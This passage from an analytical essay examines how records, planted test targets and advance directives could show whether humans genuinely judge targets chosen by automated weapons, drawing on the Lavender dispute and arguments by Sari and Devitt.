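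The log can also list which images and reports the reviewer opened. The number of files matters less than whether the reviewer saw the one that contradicted the recommendation, such as a recent image of children in a playground. If the rules reward opening files, reviewers will click through all of them, and a long list will look like diligence. Asking for a short written reason gives better evidence, at least until reviewers start pasting the same sentence into every record.

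Supervisors can plant false targets among the proposals and count how many the reviewer rejects. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The rejection rate is probably the most useful sign of human judgement, because supervisors know the right answers in advance, but estimating it well takes a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches two of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

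Planting errors also changes how people search. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A week with many planted errors will therefore overstate how well reviewers perform in an ordinary week. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors by an odd file number or an unlikely location, and then catch all of them while approving real errors. Good planted errors would copy mistakes that investigators have found in real attacks. The weapons system must also automatically block any attack on a planted target, because a false target that a reviewer approves may have the coordinates of a real house.

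The Holbrook experiment suggests another test. For a random sample of targets, the console could hide the software's label until the reviewer had entered a judgement, then show it and record any change. If the reviewer switches to the software's answer almost every time, the later approvals are weak evidence of the reviewer's own view. But switching is sometimes right, and a reviewer who wants to seem independent can refuse to switch even when the software has the better evidence.

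These signs work better for assessing a unit over several months than for judging one officer's approval of one attack. They also become less reliable when promotion depends on them. A force could reduce this problem by varying the tests and giving the results to auditors outside the chain of command, but reviewers would still adapt to what they thought the auditors wanted.

### Approvals that cover a group

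A commander who signs a list of 300 targets after an hour's briefing has had an average of 12 seconds to consider each one. This may be acceptable if analysts and lawyers examined every target properly beforehand. The record should then include their work on each target and state that the commander approved the list as a whole. If the software copies the commander's name into 300 separate entries, the record will wrongly suggest that the commander decided on each target individually.

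Part of the dispute over Lavender concerns group approval. The magazines reported that officers had sweeping permission to adopt the program's lists, while the IDF says its procedures do not allow strikes by category without an individual assessment of each strike. A record would support the IDF's claim only if it contained an assessment for each person, with its own evidence and estimate of civilian harm. A paragraph repeated with only the name changed would be evidence against the claim.

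A commander can judge a formation of tanks as a whole if the tanks are together and the image shows nothing else. The record should hold that image, the number of vehicles, the boundary of the area and the time when the approval lapses. It should also state what the weapon must do if the tanks split up or a civilian lorry drives in among them.

### Targets that a weapon finds after activation

An approval given at launch raises a legal problem as well. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify targets as far as feasible, under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, into four elements:

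1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing how reliable the information is;
3. deciding whether the person or object is legally a military objective;
4. individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the earlier steps refer.

The argument depends on the treaty's reference to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as a duty concerning particular people and objects. An operator may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When a weapon searches for its own target, the operator has no particular object to classify at launch. The operator can decide in advance which category is lawful, but verification remains incomplete until the weapon has found something. Nor can anyone weigh the harm to civilians near the target while its location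 is unknown.

The amount of judgement left to the machine varies. Before launching a Harpy, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load a library of their signals. The drone compares the emissions it detects with that library. A matching signal also places the radar in the lawful category, so little further judgement is needed. Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical use of the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition. If sent to search an area for several types of vehicle, it would classify each candidate by learned visual features, rank the matches and track one until impact. Those features are only indirect evidence that a vehicle is lawful to attack, and more can go wrong than with the Harpy.

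Sari uses this against the ICRC, which holds that people must make the legal assessments, and so must make them at activation for every possible strike in the area and period. On Sari's reasoning, nobody can fully do this, so either every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe, or a machine may carry out part of the verification. Sari accepts that a machine may do so, and would in some circumstances let a capable one carry out all four elements. But if people can feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the law requires their involvement, other things being equal.

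The point about timing is convincing, but the conclusion about machines is more open to dispute. The ICRC could reply that a user can restrict a weapon so tightly that the assessment at launch covers anything it could hit, for instance by limiting it to warships in a stretch of open sea without civilian traffic. The user would still be judging a category, but the chance that an individual ship fell outside it might be very small. This reply is weaker when the search area is larger and civilians enter it.

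If Sari is right, a record of the launch approval covers only part of the verification. For each of the four elements, the log should record whether a person or the machine performed it, when, and on what data. A Harpy's record would need to include the signal library version, the search area, the detected signal and the quality of the match. The image-seeking weapon would also have to store pictures of the candidates it passed over, its ranking, an unbroken track of the chosen vehicle and a final image wide enough to show the surroundings.

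Sari also describes three ways to handle civilian harm after launch, and each needs different evidence. If the weapon sends its data to a person for a decision, the record should contain the data that person received and the decision they made. If software makes the assessment, investigators need its inputs and the rule it applied. If the weapon breaks off an attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects, the log should include the attacks it abandoned, because a weapon that never abandons an attack may be failing to detect civilians or civilian objects.

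### Directives written in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that commanders can take responsibility for a weapon's later actions by making careful decisions beforehand. Devitt bases this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for periods when the weapon is out of contact or acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

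The commander would first work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down very fast operations and speed up very slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would then set out the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the permitted missions and conditions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is accountable for each function. It would also specify what the weapon must record.

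On Devitt's view, a commander who signs an approval is responsible only if they are free to refuse, know enough to foresee the consequences and are able to reason about them. A commander who receives only the information that supports a decision already made does not meet these conditions. Devitt notes that medical directives carry more legal weight when the patient has had sustained conversations with experts, and would apply a similar test to commanders.

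The medical comparison also shows what could go wrong. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and nobody can discuss every situation in advance. A battlefield where an opponent is trying to deceive the weapon is hardly easier to predict. Devitt answers that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for. This answer is reasonable for a torpedo sent against a particular ship, one of the less controversial examples, but much less so for a drone hunting vehicles in a town.

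Devitt and Sari partly answer different questions. A good directive can show who accepted the risk of using the weapon and within which limits, and that may be enough to hold a commander responsible. It cannot contain a judgement about a vehicle that nobody had yet seen. In a sense, though, it can be better evidence of thought than an approval given in seconds. If a commander saw the weapon mistake a school bus for a troop carrier in a simulation and then reduced the search area in the directive, the change shows that the commander understood the danger and acted on it.

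To preserve that evidence, the state would have to keep the drafts, the simulation results shown to the commander, the experts' objections, the commander's changes and the version loaded into the weapon. After the attack, an investigator could compare the conditions in the directive with what the sensors recorded. If the directive assumed an empty road and the final image shows a market, the weapon should have broken off the attack, or the directive should have required it to. However, commanders might sign a 60-page directive that their staff had written and they had barely read, in which case the approval at launch would involve as little judgement as one given in 20 seconds.
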